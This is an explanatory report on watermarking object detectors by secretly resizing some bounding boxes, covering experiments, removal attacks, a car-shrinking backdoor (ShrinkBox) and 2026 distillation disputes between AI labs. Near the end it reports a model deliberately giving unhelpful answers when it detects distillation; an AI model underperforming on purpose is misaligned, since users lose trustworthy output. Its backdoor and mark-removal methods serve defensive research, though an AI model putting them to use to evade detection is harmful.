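The rule limits δ so that a box can't become wider or taller than the photograph, but a box near the edge can still stick out. If a car's centre is 60 pixels from the left edge and its box is 110 pixels wide, the box starts 5 pixels inside the photograph. At δ = 1.2, it would start 6 pixels outside. Unless the API cut the box off at the edge, an attacker could notice the impossible coordinates.

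Every customer who sends the same photograph gets the same answer, but the owner can't tell which account was used to make a copy of the model, which DAWN makes possible. In video, a car whose features lie near the edge of the cluster might have an enlarged box in one frame and a normal one in the next. A viewer would hardly notice a 5% enlargement, but software that tracks a car's size over time might register a sudden change.

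### Why the boxes get larger

Koda and Morikawa consider enlarging a box one of the least harmful changes because the enlarged box still surrounds the whole object. A smaller box cuts off the object's edges, and a shifted box cuts off one side. The API would have to shift the 100-pixel box sideways by about 5 pixels to lower the IoU to 0.907.

A sideways shift would probably also be harder for a copy to learn than resizing around the centre. Training software often mirrors photographs at random, which turns a shift to the right into a shift to the left but doesn't affect the resizing.

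Some evidence suggests that people mind oversized boxes less than undersized ones. Strafforello, Rajasekar and colleagues (2022), in *Humans disagree with the IoU for measuring object detector localization error*, showed more than 70 people pairs of boxes, one too large and one too small, with the same IoU. At IoUs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, participants clearly preferred the larger box. At 0.9, most either had no preference or were as likely to have no preference as to prefer the larger box, approximately. The choice between enlarging and shrinking should therefore matter to viewers at δ = 1.2, where the IoU is 0.694, but hardly matter at δ = 1.05. The participants were members of the research group and their peers, so they may not be typical customers.

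The same researchers tested shifted boxes at an IoU of 0.5. For objects with a distinct front and back, participants preferred a box that covered the front. Most watermarks would need a much smaller shift, but this preference suggests that shifting the box off the front of a car is a poor choice.

In a follow-up study, *Aligning Object Detector Bounding Boxes with Human Preference*, Strafforello, Kayhan and colleagues (2024) asked 123 people to choose among boxes from real detectors, shown at 0.5, 0.67, 1, 1.5 and 2 times their original area. The participants chose the enlarged boxes more often than the originals. An area of 1.5 times the original corresponds to δ = 1.22, slightly above the δ of the strongest watermark.

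The usual scores don't reflect this preference. When the researchers multiplied the area of every box from one detector by 1.5, its average precision at an IoU of 0.5 fell from 54.1% to 38.4%. Multiplying the area by 0.67 instead lowered it to 37.1%, so enlarging and shrinking the boxes reduced the score by almost the same amount. A watermark has far less effect on the score because it changes only a few percent of the boxes.

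These studies concern only boxes that people look at. When another program uses the box, such as to trace the object's outline or estimate a person's pose, Strafforello and colleagues consider a tight box reasonable. An enlarged box would include more background, though it would keep the whole object in view.

### Pairing objects and measuring their sizes

To test a suspect detector, the owner prepares a key-set of photographs that contain both trigger objects and other objects. The owner runs the target model f on them and sends them to the suspect model g through its API. The key-set needs no human annotations because the test only compares the two models, as Koda and Morikawa note in the first version of their paper.

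In the published procedure, the owner queries both models through their APIs. Followed as written, the test would miss a good copy, because the owner's API enlarges the trigger boxes and the copy would return boxes of the same size. The published size distributions are centred near 1 for unmarked models and shifted for marked ones, which suggests that Koda and Morikawa used the target's unmarked boxes. The owner should therefore switch off the marking for the test.

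The owner then pairs the two models' boxes as described earlier, matching those that have the same category and an IoU above η. For a paired object o, let o_f and o_g be the target's and the suspect's predictions, with boxes bb_f and bb_g.

In the first version, Koda and Morikawa set η to 0.7, which excludes boxes that have grown by the full 20%. At δ = 1.2, the test would therefore rely on trigger objects whose boxes the copy enlarged by less than 20%. They did find fewer pairs of trigger objects at δ = 0.8 and 1.2.

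The owner divides the paired objects into V, those with the trigger, and Vᶜ, those without it. The numbers of objects in them are |V| and |Vᶜ|. The suspiciousness score is

S = (Σ_V d(o_f, o_g) / |V|) / (Σ_Vᶜ d(o_f, o_g) / |Vᶜ|)

where d measures how much the two answers for an object differ. The score is thus the average difference for trigger objects divided by the average for all others. Koda and Morikawa offer two versions of d:

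d_IoU = 1 − IoU(bb_f, bb_g)

d_scale = (w_g/w_f)^sgn(δ_w − 1) × (h_g/h_f)^sgn(δ_h − 1)

Here w and h are the width and height of each model's box, and sgn gives 1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. If the owner enlarged the trigger boxes, d_scale is the suspect's box area divided by the target's. If the owner shrank them, it is the inverse of that ratio, so a copy that has learned the mark should get a high score in both cases. Koda and Morikawa used d_scale in their experiments.

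### A score worked out by hand

Suppose the owner used δ = 1.05 and tests two suspect models on five invented objects. The first two objects are small cars with the trigger. The target's boxes are unmarked. All sizes are in pixels.

| Object | Target's box | Copy's box | d_scale, copy | Innocent model's box | d_scale, innocent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small car | 100 × 50 | 104 × 52 | 1.082 | 101 × 50 | 1.010 |
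| Small car | 80 × 40 | 84 × 42 | 1.103 | 79 × 40 | 0.988 |
| Person | 30 × 80 | 30 × 81 | 1.013 | 31 × 80 | 1.033 |
| Bicycle | 60 × 40 | 59 × 40 | 0.983 | 60 × 39 | 0.975 |
| Bus | 200 × 100 | 202 × 100 | 1.010 | 199 × 101 | 1.005 |

For the copy, the average is 1.092 for the two cars and 1.002 for the other three objects, so S = 1.09. For the innocent model, the averages are 0.999 and 1.004, so S = 0.99. A copy that learned the mark perfectly and made no other errors would score 1.05², or about 1.10, because both width and height grow by 5%.

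Assuming the boxes share their centres, the copy scores 6.5 with d_IoU and the innocent model 0.47. The gap looks much larger, but d_IoU ignores the direction of an error. Suppose the innocent model had drawn the two cars too small, at 96 × 48 and 76 × 38. Its score would then look suspicious with d_IoU (3.7) but not with d_scale (0.91). An innocent model that is less precise on small cars could get a high score with d_IoU, whereas its errors would tend to cancel out with d_scale.

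Dividing by the other objects' size ratios removes any bias that affects all boxes equally. If a competitor's detector makes every box 3% wider and taller, all its size ratios rise by 6.1% and S stays the same. The division doesn't correct for a bias that affects some objects more than others.

After finding that people prefer large boxes, Strafforello and colleagues retrained three detectors with a loss that penalises a box more for being too small than for being too large. At one setting, the boxes became about 20% larger than the correct ones on average, and boxes around small objects grew more than those around medium and large ones. If most of an owner's trigger objects were small in the photographs, a detector trained this way could score above 1 even if it wasn't copied from the owner's. The owner could reduce the problem by comparing trigger objects only with other objects of similar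 size.

### What the marking adds to each query

The API has to run the feature extractor once for every detected object. PyTorch's *efficientnet_b4* reference page lists 19.3 million weights for the network and 4.39 billion operations for a 380 by 380 pixel crop. Hugging Face's *Model card for tf_efficientnet_b4.aa_in1k* lists 4.5 billion multiply-adds for a version of the same network, so PyTorch apparently counts a multiplication and an addition together as one operation. Counting them separately gives about 9 billion operations per object.

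Koda and Morikawa's target model was YOLOv8s, a small detector. Ultralytics, its developer, reports that it has 11.2 million weights and needs 28.6 billion operations for an image of 640 by 640 pixels. The operation count probably includes multiplications and additions separately. If so, processing three objects takes almost as much computation as the detection itself.

The added computation therefore depends on how many objects each photograph contains. The VOC07 training photographs contain about 3.1 objects each, so marking would roughly double the computation. It would almost triple for the COCO-based dataset, which has 5.9 objects per photograph, and rise by about a third for the traffic-sign photographs, which have 1.1.

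These figures are estimates of arithmetic, not measured delays, and the API can process all the crops from a photograph together. The extra work is relatively small for a large detector. YOLOv8x, the largest of the family, needs 257.8 billion operations per image, so six objects would add about a fifth. Comparing an object with the stored cluster takes very little time, since VOC07 at 2% has only about 157 lists to check. An owner could presumably reduce the computation further with a smaller feature extractor, as long as it still found a usable cluster.

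### What has to stay secret

Koda and Morikawa published their code and trained models as *Source code for "Bounding-box Watermarking"* (2025), so an owner has to assume that attackers know the method. The most important secret is the trigger cluster. An attacker who knows both the cluster and δ can restore each marked box by dividing its width and height by δ. Without δ, the attacker can still redraw the trigger boxes by hand, about 140 boxes on VOC07 at 2%. Knowing δ alone is much less useful, because the attacker can't tell which boxes to correct.

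An attacker might be able to find the cluster without seeing the owner's files. The search follows a fixed procedure, EfficientNet-B4 is public, and Koda and Morikawa assume that the attacker has photographs from the target's domain. The attacker could run the same search on those photographs and find much the same group of small cars. An owner could make this harder by using a private feature extractor or by choosing one of several dense clusters at random.

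The owner should also keep the key-set private until the test. A suspect who knew the photographs in advance could return corrected boxes for them and leave the rest of the service unchanged. During the test, the suspect sees the photographs but isn't told which objects belong to V, and can infer little about this from a photograph of a street.

In a dispute, however, the owner has to show someone how they computed the score. All copies carry the same mark, so if the cluster becomes public, the makers of every other copy can use it to retrain their models. A judge who keeps the evidence confidential, as in DAWN's procedure, would prevent this.

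The judge would also need proof that the owner chose the cluster before the suspect model appeared. Otherwise a dishonest accuser could try hundreds of clusters on an innocent detector and present the one whose boxes happened to be largest. To rule this out, the owner can publish a dated commitment to the feature extractor, the cluster, δ, η and the key-set.

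## What the tests of bounding-box watermarking show

Koda and Morikawa tested their method by acting as both the provider and the attacker. For each of three datasets, they trained a target model, sent it a second set of photographs and trained copies on the boxes it returned. The target was YOLOv8s, a small detector, and the copies were YOLOv8n, a smaller model from the same family.

VOC07 has everyday photographs of objects in 20 categories, and TrafficSigns has 15 categories of road signs and traffic lights. The third dataset, COCO minitrain, is a 25,000-image subset of COCO with 80 categories. Koda and Morikawa trained the target model on about 5,000 of these images and took the attacker's photographs from COCO's original validation set.

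They trained three kinds of detector on the attacker's photographs:

- Marked copies learned from the target's answers after the API had resized the boxes of trigger objects.
- Unmarked copies learned from the target's answers without any resizing.
- Independent models learned from the human annotations that come with each dataset.

Koda and Morikawa tested every combination of three shares of altered objects (1%, 2% and 3%) and six values of δ, which gives 18 settings per dataset and 54 in total. For each setting, they compared 30 marked copies with 30 independent models. The models within each group differed only in their random seeds.

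The table gives the average mAP50 of each kind of model. The marked copies are those with the strongest enlargement, 20% for the bounding boxes of 3% of objects.

| Dataset | Objects in the attacker's training photographs | Target | Independent models | Unmarked copies | Marked copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC07 | 7,012 | 70.8% | 71.4% | 67.4% | 67.4% |
| TrafficSigns | 768 | 96.6% | 82.3% | 82.4% | 82.5% |
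| COCO minitrain | 26,808 | 64.8% | 53.1% | 52.3% | 52.2% |

The copies reached between 81% and 95% of the target's score, so the extraction worked reasonably well. In all 54 settings, the average mAP50 of the marked copies was within 0.4 percentage points of the unmarked copies', so an attacker who checked a copy's mAP50 would see no sign of the mark.

### How well the test separated copies from independent models

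The next table gives the AUROC for telling copies from independent models (50% is no better than guessing). The shares of altered boxes are estimates, because the owner chose them on the training set and the share in the attacker's photographs can differ.

| Dataset and share | Altered boxes, about | δ = 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | Unmarked copies | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
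| VOC07, 1% | 70 | 91.6 | 78.7 | 63.2 | 30.6 | 43.4 | 51.7 | 66.7 |
| VOC07, 2% | 140 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 7.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| VOC07, 3% | 210 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 30.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| TrafficSigns, 1% | 8 | 93.4 | 92.6 | 94.1 | 12.1 | 20.1 | 52.1 | 95.1 |
| TrafficSigns, 2% | 15 | 100 | 92.8 | 93.6 | 35.8 | 71.8 | 94.6 | 100 |
| TrafficSigns, 3% | 23 | 100 | 100 | 96.7 | 38.1 | 90.9 | 99.9 | 100 |
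| COCO minitrain, 1% | 268 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 12.9 | 54.2 | 98.1 | 100 |
| COCO minitrain, 2% | 536 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 6.8 | 94.7 | 100 | 100 |
| COCO minitrain, 3% | 804 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 86.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In 32 of the 54 settings, every marked copy scored higher than every independent model. The best-known result is for VOC07, where enlarging 2% of the boxes by 5% was enough to achieve this separation. With 1% of the boxes enlarged, only four of 18 settings achieved it, all on COCO minitrain.

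The number of altered boxes explains part of this. One percent of the attacker's traffic signs is only about eight signs, so it is surprising that the copies learned anything from them. COCO minitrain has by far the most altered boxes and the best results.

But VOC07 at 1% has about nine times as many altered boxes as TrafficSigns at 1%, and its AUROC at δ = 1.2 is much lower (66.7% against 95.1%). Koda and Morikawa attribute this to the trigger, which on VOC07 was a group of coarse, barely recognisable crops at 1% and small cars at 2%. A copy may fail to learn a rule about a vaguely defined kind of object from 70 examples, though a dozen or so are apparently enough when the kind is clear.

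### Unmarked copies already differ from independent models

If the trigger objects did not distinguish unmarked copies from independent models, the AUROC for unmarked copies should be about 50%. Instead, it ranges from 6.8% to 86.4%. An AUROC of 6.8% means that the unmarked copies scored lower than the independent models in 93% of pairs, a difference as clear as an AUROC of 93% but in the opposite direction.

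The scale-based score is calculated differently depending on whether the owner enlarged or shrank the boxes, and for unmarked copies the owner did neither. Koda and Morikawa seem to have used the calculation for enlarged boxes, since the first version of their paper links a high AUROC for unmarked copies to unusually large boxes. If so, unmarked copies drew relatively smaller boxes around trigger objects than independent models did in eight of the nine rows.

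This is probably because copies learn from the target's predicted boxes, while independent models learn from the annotators' boxes. If the target drew slightly tighter boxes around small cars than the annotators did, independent models' boxes would look slightly enlarged compared with the target's, and copies' boxes would not.

These differences make the best-known result more convincing. On VOC07 at 2%, the unmarked copies scored below the independent models in 92% of pairs, but when the boxes were enlarged by only 5%, the marked copies scored above the independent models in all 900 pairs. The mark also had an effect in some settings that look like failures in the table. For TrafficSigns at 1%, the AUROC rose from 12.1% without a mark to 20.1%, 52.1% and 95.1% as the boxes grew.

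For shrunken boxes, the differences make several results less impressive. Reversing the direction of the score turns an AUROC of 12.1% into roughly 87.9%, so unmarked copies of the TrafficSigns target would have scored about 88% in a test for shrunken boxes. Shrinking eight boxes by 5% raised this only to 94.1%. On VOC07 at 1%, a 5% shrinkage scored 63.2%, below the roughly 69% that unmarked copies would have scored.

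Shrinking the boxes reached 100% in 18 of 27 settings, and enlarging them did so in 14. Some of that advantage probably comes from the head start and would disappear against a competitor whose annotators drew boxes differently. The published results don't directly compare marked copies with unmarked ones, a comparison that would isolate the effect of the mark.

An owner can't rely on the direction of the difference either. On COCO minitrain, the AUROC for unmarked copies was 6.8% with the 2% trigger and 86.4% with the 3% trigger.

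### Copies with other architectures

In the main experiments, the copy was nearly the same network as the target. Koda and Morikawa also tried copies built on Faster R-CNN, an older two-stage detector, and RT-DETR, which uses a transformer. They altered 2% of boxes with δ = 1.2. The AUROC was 100% for RT-DETR on all three datasets, and for Faster R-CNN on VOC07 and COCO minitrain. For Faster R-CNN on TrafficSigns it was 92.9%, but those copies were weaker detectors, with an mAP50 of 69.8% compared with 82.5% for YOLOv8n.

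The paper doesn't specify whether the independent models in this test also had the new architecture. If they were still YOLOv8n, the score could partly reflect the difference between the two architectures.

Koda and Morikawa expect stronger copies to learn the mark better, because a model that imitates the target more closely should also imitate its altered boxes. Some separate evidence for this comes from *ShrinkBox*, in which Shahzad, Hanif and colleagues (2025) built a backdoor attack that makes a detector draw boxes too small around cars with a patch on them. They trained six YOLO models of different sizes on street scenes from the KITTI dataset and counted the attack as successful when a predicted box's height was closer to the shrunken height than to the true one.

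When 1% of the eligible cars were altered, or about 148 boxes, the attack worked on 31% of cars for the smallest of the three YOLOv10 models tested and 87% for the largest. At 2%, the success rates for three YOLOv9 models were 82%, 88% and 92%, from smallest to largest. These rates don't carry over to bounding-box watermarking, because a bright patch in the middle of a car is much easier to learn than "small car". The trend with size is still encouraging for an owner, since Koda and Morikawa's main copies used the smallest YOLOv8 model and larger copies may learn the watermark better.

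### Photographs from a different source

An attacker may not have photographs similar to the target's training data. Koda and Morikawa tested this case with a target trained on VOC07 and an attacker who used COCO minitrain, with δ = 1.1.

| Share chosen by the owner | Share altered in the attacker's data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.60% | 4.0% |
| 3% | 0.63% | 100% |
| 5% | 2.72% | 100% |

They conclude that the owner needs a stronger mark as the gap between the two sets of photographs grows. The first two rows don't fit this well, because the API altered almost the same share of the attacker's boxes in both, but the AUROC went from nearly the worst possible value to the best.

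The trigger is again the more likely cause. The owner's choice of 1% or 3% determines which cluster the search finds, and the 1% cluster on VOC07 was the one with unrecognisable crops. An AUROC of 4% would also be unexpected if the mark had simply failed to transfer, because the copies should then score about the same as unmarked copies. Unmarked copies may have scored very low here, but the paper gives no result for them with these photographs. Without that result, the two results of 100% are also harder to interpret, because a natural difference between the models could have contributed to them.

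Koda and Morikawa argue that such attackers matter less because their copies' mAP50 fell from 67.4% to 39.6%, which is 56% of the target's score. This seems too dismissive, since the *MEAOD* attack reached 65–85% of the target's score with carefully chosen photographs from other collections. An attacker could combine that method with pictures in which the owner's trigger is rare.

If the attacker's photographs contain no trigger objects, the API alters nothing and the copy can't learn the mark. To avoid this, Koda and Morikawa suggest always altering a fixed share of the boxes, which they describe as nearly the same as using a random trigger.

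### Compact and random triggers

Koda and Morikawa also tried trigger objects picked at random instead of a dense cluster. At a share of 3% and δ = 1.05, the AUROC fell from 100% to 94.2% on VOC07 and from 90.9% to 81.4% on TrafficSigns. It stayed at 100% on COCO minitrain.

In the first version of the paper, the random trigger matched the compact trigger on VOC07 and TrafficSigns once the boxes were 20% larger. A provider worried that an attacker could find the dense cluster by repeating the search might therefore prefer a random trigger and accept a somewhat larger change to the boxes.

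It is unclear how much of the remaining gap comes from compactness. In the main table, the reactions of unmarked copies differ between triggers by far more than nine percentage points, and the comparison has no unmarked copies for the random trigger.

### Attempts to remove the mark

Koda and Morikawa tried to remove the mark from finished copies by pruning them and by fine-tuning them on photographs with correct human annotations. They also tried neural attention distillation, which trains the copy's middle layers to match those of a cleaner "teacher" model. They conclude that none of these methods removes the mark without making the copy a worse detector. A more elaborate method, fine-pruning, badly damaged the copies.

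All of these tests used δ = 1.2, the strongest enlargement. Nobody seems to have tested whether the 5% enlargement, which makes the method look discreet, survives pruning or fine-tuning. The margin is much smaller at 5% than at 20%, where a copy can lose half of the enlargement it learned and still stand out.

The fine-tuning attacker also had little data. The correctly annotated photographs contained 806 objects for VOC07, 87 for TrafficSigns and 2,915 for COCO minitrain. If 2% of them were trigger objects, the attacker had about 16, two and 58 trigger objects with correct boxes. For TrafficSigns, two examples are hardly enough to test whether fine-tuning on correct boxes would erase the watermark.

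The distillation test has a related problem, because its teacher was the fine-tuned copy, which still carried the mark in the fine-tuning test. A copy trained to match a marked teacher has no obvious reason to lose its own mark. A teacher trained only on correct annotations would be a harder test, though an attacker with enough annotations to train a good teacher would have less need to copy a model.

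### An attacker who corrects most of the boxes

In the last test, the owner marked 3% of objects, and the attacker cleaned the API's outputs before training. Koda and Morikawa assumed the attacker had a program that catches 80% of the altered boxes, rather than building one, and replaced the caught boxes with the target's original ones.

| Dataset | Altered boxes left, about | δ = 1.05 | δ = 1.1 | δ = 1.2 |
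|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC07 | 42 | 100 → 72.1 | 100 → 86.3 | 100 → 95.2 |
| TrafficSigns | 5 | 90.9 → 41.1 | 99.9 → 59.0 | 100 → 62.4 |
| COCO minitrain | 161 | 100 → 99.6 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |

On TrafficSigns, correction practically removed the mark at δ = 1.05: copies scored 41.1%, close to the 38.1% for unmarked copies. On COCO minitrain, correction barely helped the attacker, partly because many altered boxes remained. But unmarked copies there scored 86.4%, so only the part of the score above that level can be attributed to the mark.

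The trigger's effect is clearest on VOC07. With about 42 altered boxes left, the AUROC at δ = 1.2 was 95.2%, compared with 66.7% for 70 boxes with the vague trigger.

Koda and Morikawa stress that a real attacker would struggle to reach 80%, because detectors' boxes vary in size even without a watermark. That is true for single boxes, but an attacker who repeated the owner's cluster search could average over groups of similar objects. The attacker could also redraw every box with another tool, without having to find the altered ones. No one has published a test of either approach.

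General tools for finding backdoors in object detectors seem unlikely to catch a bounding-box watermark. *ODPure* (2026), which removes backdoors from detectors, describes three kinds of attack: wrong categories, missing objects and ghost objects. A resized box is none of these. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that classifier defences don't transfer to detectors because they assume one label per image, and that ODSCAN, a defence built for detectors, fails when the attack has no specific pair of victim and target classes. Bounding-box watermarking has no such pair because it doesn't change the object's class.

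Bounding-box watermarking might not withstand an attack designed specifically against it. Marks in classifiers had also resisted the standard methods until Xiao and colleagues designed an attack that exploited a weakness the marks shared. No one appears to have published such an attack on bounding-box watermarking, or a replication of the experiments. Replication should be feasible because *Source code for "Bounding-box Watermarking"* includes 35.8 GB of trained models.

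### The pedestrian dataset in the first version

The first version of the paper, from 2024, used CityPersons as its third dataset instead of COCO minitrain. CityPersons has pedestrians and riders in city streets. The VOC07 and TrafficSigns results are the same in both versions. The table gives the AUROC for CityPersons, where the owner marked up to 5% of objects.

| Share | δ = 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | Unmarked copies | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
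|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26.6 | 21.8 | 25.1 | 81.2 | 76.7 | 79.4 | 75.9 |
| 3% | 85.2 | 83.6 | 74.9 | 52.2 | 72.7 | 79.1 | 83.7 |
| 5% | 83.2 | 69.2 | 50.6 | 87.1 | 96.4 | 99.0 | 99.9 |

None of the 18 settings with CityPersons reached 100%. Replacing CityPersons with COCO minitrain raised the number of perfect results from 17 of 54 to 32 of 54, and no change to the method explains the increase. The published version doesn't mention CityPersons. COCO minitrain also has about 12 times as many objects in the attacker's photographs, which makes the mark easier to learn.

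At 1%, the test did slightly worse with enlarged boxes than with no mark. At 5%, where the results look good, unmarked copies already scored 87.1%. The first version describes this as an unintentional backdoor: the unmarked copies tended to draw large boxes around trigger objects, and the mark strengthened that tendency, which the owner can't control. The published version reports a similar case in COCO minitrain at 3% but doesn't discuss it.

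The poor results probably come from the trigger again. The cluster search picked dark, coarse crops that were barely recognisable as people. Correcting 80% of the altered boxes lowered the AUROC at 5% and δ = 1.2 from 99.9% to 87.1%, the same figure as for unmarked copies.

On CityPersons, the test can reach an AUROC of 99.9% when the mark changes box area by only about 3%. For unmarked copies, the median trigger box had 1.060 times the area of the target's box. With a mark of δ = 1.2, the ratio rose to 1.093. A copy that learned the mark perfectly would have drawn boxes with 1.44 times the area, though the test's overlap rule would have excluded most of those.

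For a provider protecting a pedestrian detector, these results matter at least as much as the published ones, because no other dataset in either version is as close to that use.

### What customers receive

Koda and Morikawa say the method preserves the detector's function, and they support this with the mAP50 of the marked copies. But that score measures the accuracy of the attacker's model. Honest customers receive the target detector's outputs, including the altered boxes, and the paper reports no score for those outputs.

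That score would probably be close to the target's own, because only a few percent of the boxes change and mAP50 requires an IoU of only 0.5. If the target's box is already 10% too wide and too high, enlarging it by another 20% still leaves an IoU of 0.57 with the true box, so it counts as correct. A box that starts 20% too wide and too high would drop to 0.48 and count as an error. If the required IoU were 0.75, even a perfect box would fail after a 20% enlargement, though it would easily pass after a 5% one.

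The average also doesn't show which objects are affected. If one object in ten is a car and the trigger covers 2% of all objects, all of them small cars, the API enlarges the boxes of one car in five. A customer who measures cars from these boxes then gets biased measurements for a fifth of the cars.

Shahzad and colleagues tested how their backdoor affects a program that relies on box sizes. They fed the boxes from their backdoored detectors to DECADE, a network that estimates a car's distance from features such as the height of its box. They had shrunk the boxes enough to make each car seem five metres further away. At worst, the average distance error on cars with the trigger rose from 1.67 to 5.51 metres.

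They also report that the usual accuracy score hardly changed when they altered at least 5% of the eligible cars. However, they scored the shrunken predictions against annotations they had shrunk in the same way, so the stable score shows only that the detector had learned the backdoor. The score might still have dropped if they had measured it against correct boxes.

Shrinking the bounding boxes reached 100% in more of the watermark experiments than enlarging them did. Shrinking is also more dangerous on a road, because it can make a car seem farther away than it is. If estimated distance is inversely proportional to box height, a car 40 metres away would appear to be 50 metres away with δ = 0.8 and 33 metres away with δ = 1.2.

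### Judging a single suspect

An owner can't determine from an AUROC whether one suspect's score, say 1.04, is too high for an innocent model. That requires a threshold, and the paper doesn't propose one.

The simplest rule is to accuse only models that score above all 30 independent ones. Because the AUROC is 100%, this would catch every copy in the experiment. But if none of 30 independent models raises a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. The owner would need to test 299 independent models without a false alarm to show that the rate is below 1%, and nearly 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. For comparison, the target in DAWN's calculation is a false-alarm probability of about 5 × 10⁻²⁰.

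An owner could get a smaller number by fitting a curve to the 30 scores and calculating how far out the suspect's score lies. That works only if an innocent suspect would belong to the same population as the 30 models, which is doubtful. All the independent models in a setting were trained on the same photographs and annotations and, at least in the main experiment, had the same architecture, as if one competitor had trained the same detector 30 times. Real competitors' models would differ much more, so their scores would spread more widely.

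Annotation style alone can change a detector. For *Benchmarking a Benchmark* (2023), Zimmermann, Szeto and colleagues had annotators re-annotate all 123,287 training and validation images of COCO, with instructions to draw very precise outlines. They then trained the same kind of detector on the old and the new annotations. Each detector did better on the annotation style it was trained on. The one trained on the old annotations had an mAP50 of 61.1% on the old annotations and 58.4% on the new ones, while the one trained on the new annotations had 58.8% on the old and 60.8% on the new.

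The new annotators also split up crowds and removed many tiny objects, so box size can't explain the whole difference. Zimmermann and colleagues had expected boxes, unlike outlines, to stay nearly the same. They suspect that networks overfit to the style of their training data. Such differences in style could look like the watermark, because the watermark is so small. Enlarging the box around a 60-pixel-wide car by 5% moves each side by only 1.5 pixels.

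The experiments also give little evidence of how the result varies between owners. Koda and Morikawa apparently used one target per dataset and one compact trigger for each share, so the 54 settings cover three targets and nine triggers. Results vary so much between triggers on the same target that an owner can't assume a new trigger will work.

An owner could fill much of this gap before launching the service. The owner would need a few dozen independent detectors with different architectures, photographs and annotators, some of which may already be available for free if the categories are common. The owner would compute these detectors' scores on several candidate triggers, drop any trigger for which the scores vary widely, and then train some marked copies to check that they score well above the independent detectors.

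## Evidence from services in use

Some language model providers forbid copying in their terms. According to NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters report from November 2026, OpenAI restricts the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic bars customers from training competing systems without permission. The report also says that distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, is not illegal in itself.

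A provider's claim is therefore mainly for breach of contract. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all treated large-scale distillation by Chinese firms as a breach of contract. The provider has to show that someone collected its answers and that a competing model was trained on them. It can show the first from its own records, but the second takes evidence from the suspect model, such as a watermark. Zhao and colleagues consider the legal side of model extraction underexplored, especially on intellectual property.

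### The dispute over American language models

On September 8, 2026, three US agencies (the NSA, CISA and the FBI) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies say the companies have taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024. The agencies also think the Chinese government probably knew, though SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that they infer this without direct evidence of state direction.

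Chinese officials rejected the accusations. An embassy spokesperson called them a deliberate attack on China's AI industry (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). The commerce ministry replied that the US had itself "extensively distilled Chinese models" (ITPro, *What is AI distillation?*). In at least one reported case, the American company Thinking Machines used several models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data (newspaper report cited in Tom's Hardware, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*).

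At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. Reuters' source says they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. A US official called distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data.

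RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical defences alone are unlikely to change the incentives, and that governments might need broader policy tools. US lawmakers are considering penalties for Chinese companies found to have copied unfairly. Such penalties would require evidence against particular companies.

### What the accusers cite as evidence

The most specific public evidence comes from Anthropic's February 2026 statement *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, which describes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

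| Accused company | Exchanges | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

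Anthropic also used IP addresses and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same behaviour. The "fingerprinting" it mentions means recognising patterns in the traffic rather than in a suspect model, and none of the evidence came from a watermark.

These records show who sent the queries and what they asked for. They can also provide evidence much earlier than a watermark test, which needs a finished model. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training.

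The records are weaker evidence of what happened to the answers afterwards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a campaign by Alibaba with over 151 million exchanges between May and July. A fixed prompt made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer. According to Anthropic, Alibaba turned the transcripts into training data for its Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models, but the case study doesn't explain how Anthropic established this. Finding a watermark in those models would help support that claim.

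Developers sometimes reveal that they trained on another model's outputs, so no watermark is needed to establish the source. Reuters found a 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described training a Qwen model with about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. According to an OpenAI statement cited in Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination in his lawsuit against OpenAI that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's outputs.

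### Why silence about watermarks proves little

The accounts of the advisory in Help Net Security and SecureWorld don't mention watermarks either. Providers might still be using them without saying so, since announcing a watermark would encourage attackers to clean the answers before training, and presenting the test in public could reveal the trigger. A provider could use a positive watermark test privately to decide whom to investigate, then cite only the traffic records in public. But watermarks would also go unmentioned if no provider had ever used one.

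A vision service that watermarked its outputs by enlarging some of the boxes it returned would have another reason not to disclose this, because honest customers would learn that they were paying for slightly wrong measurements.

The agencies do recommend altering answers to suspected distillers, by giving less detailed reasoning, varied but correct explanations and an inconsistent style, or by switching to a weaker model without telling them. These changes are meant to make the answers less useful as training data. Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* reports that Claude Fable 5 already gives deliberately unhelpful answers when it detects distillation.

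A provider that already alters its answers to suspected distillers could watermark only those answers, so most honest customers would get unmarked ones. Some honest customers would still get marked answers by mistake because, as SecureWorld notes, a large business customer or someone running a benchmark can look much like a distiller.

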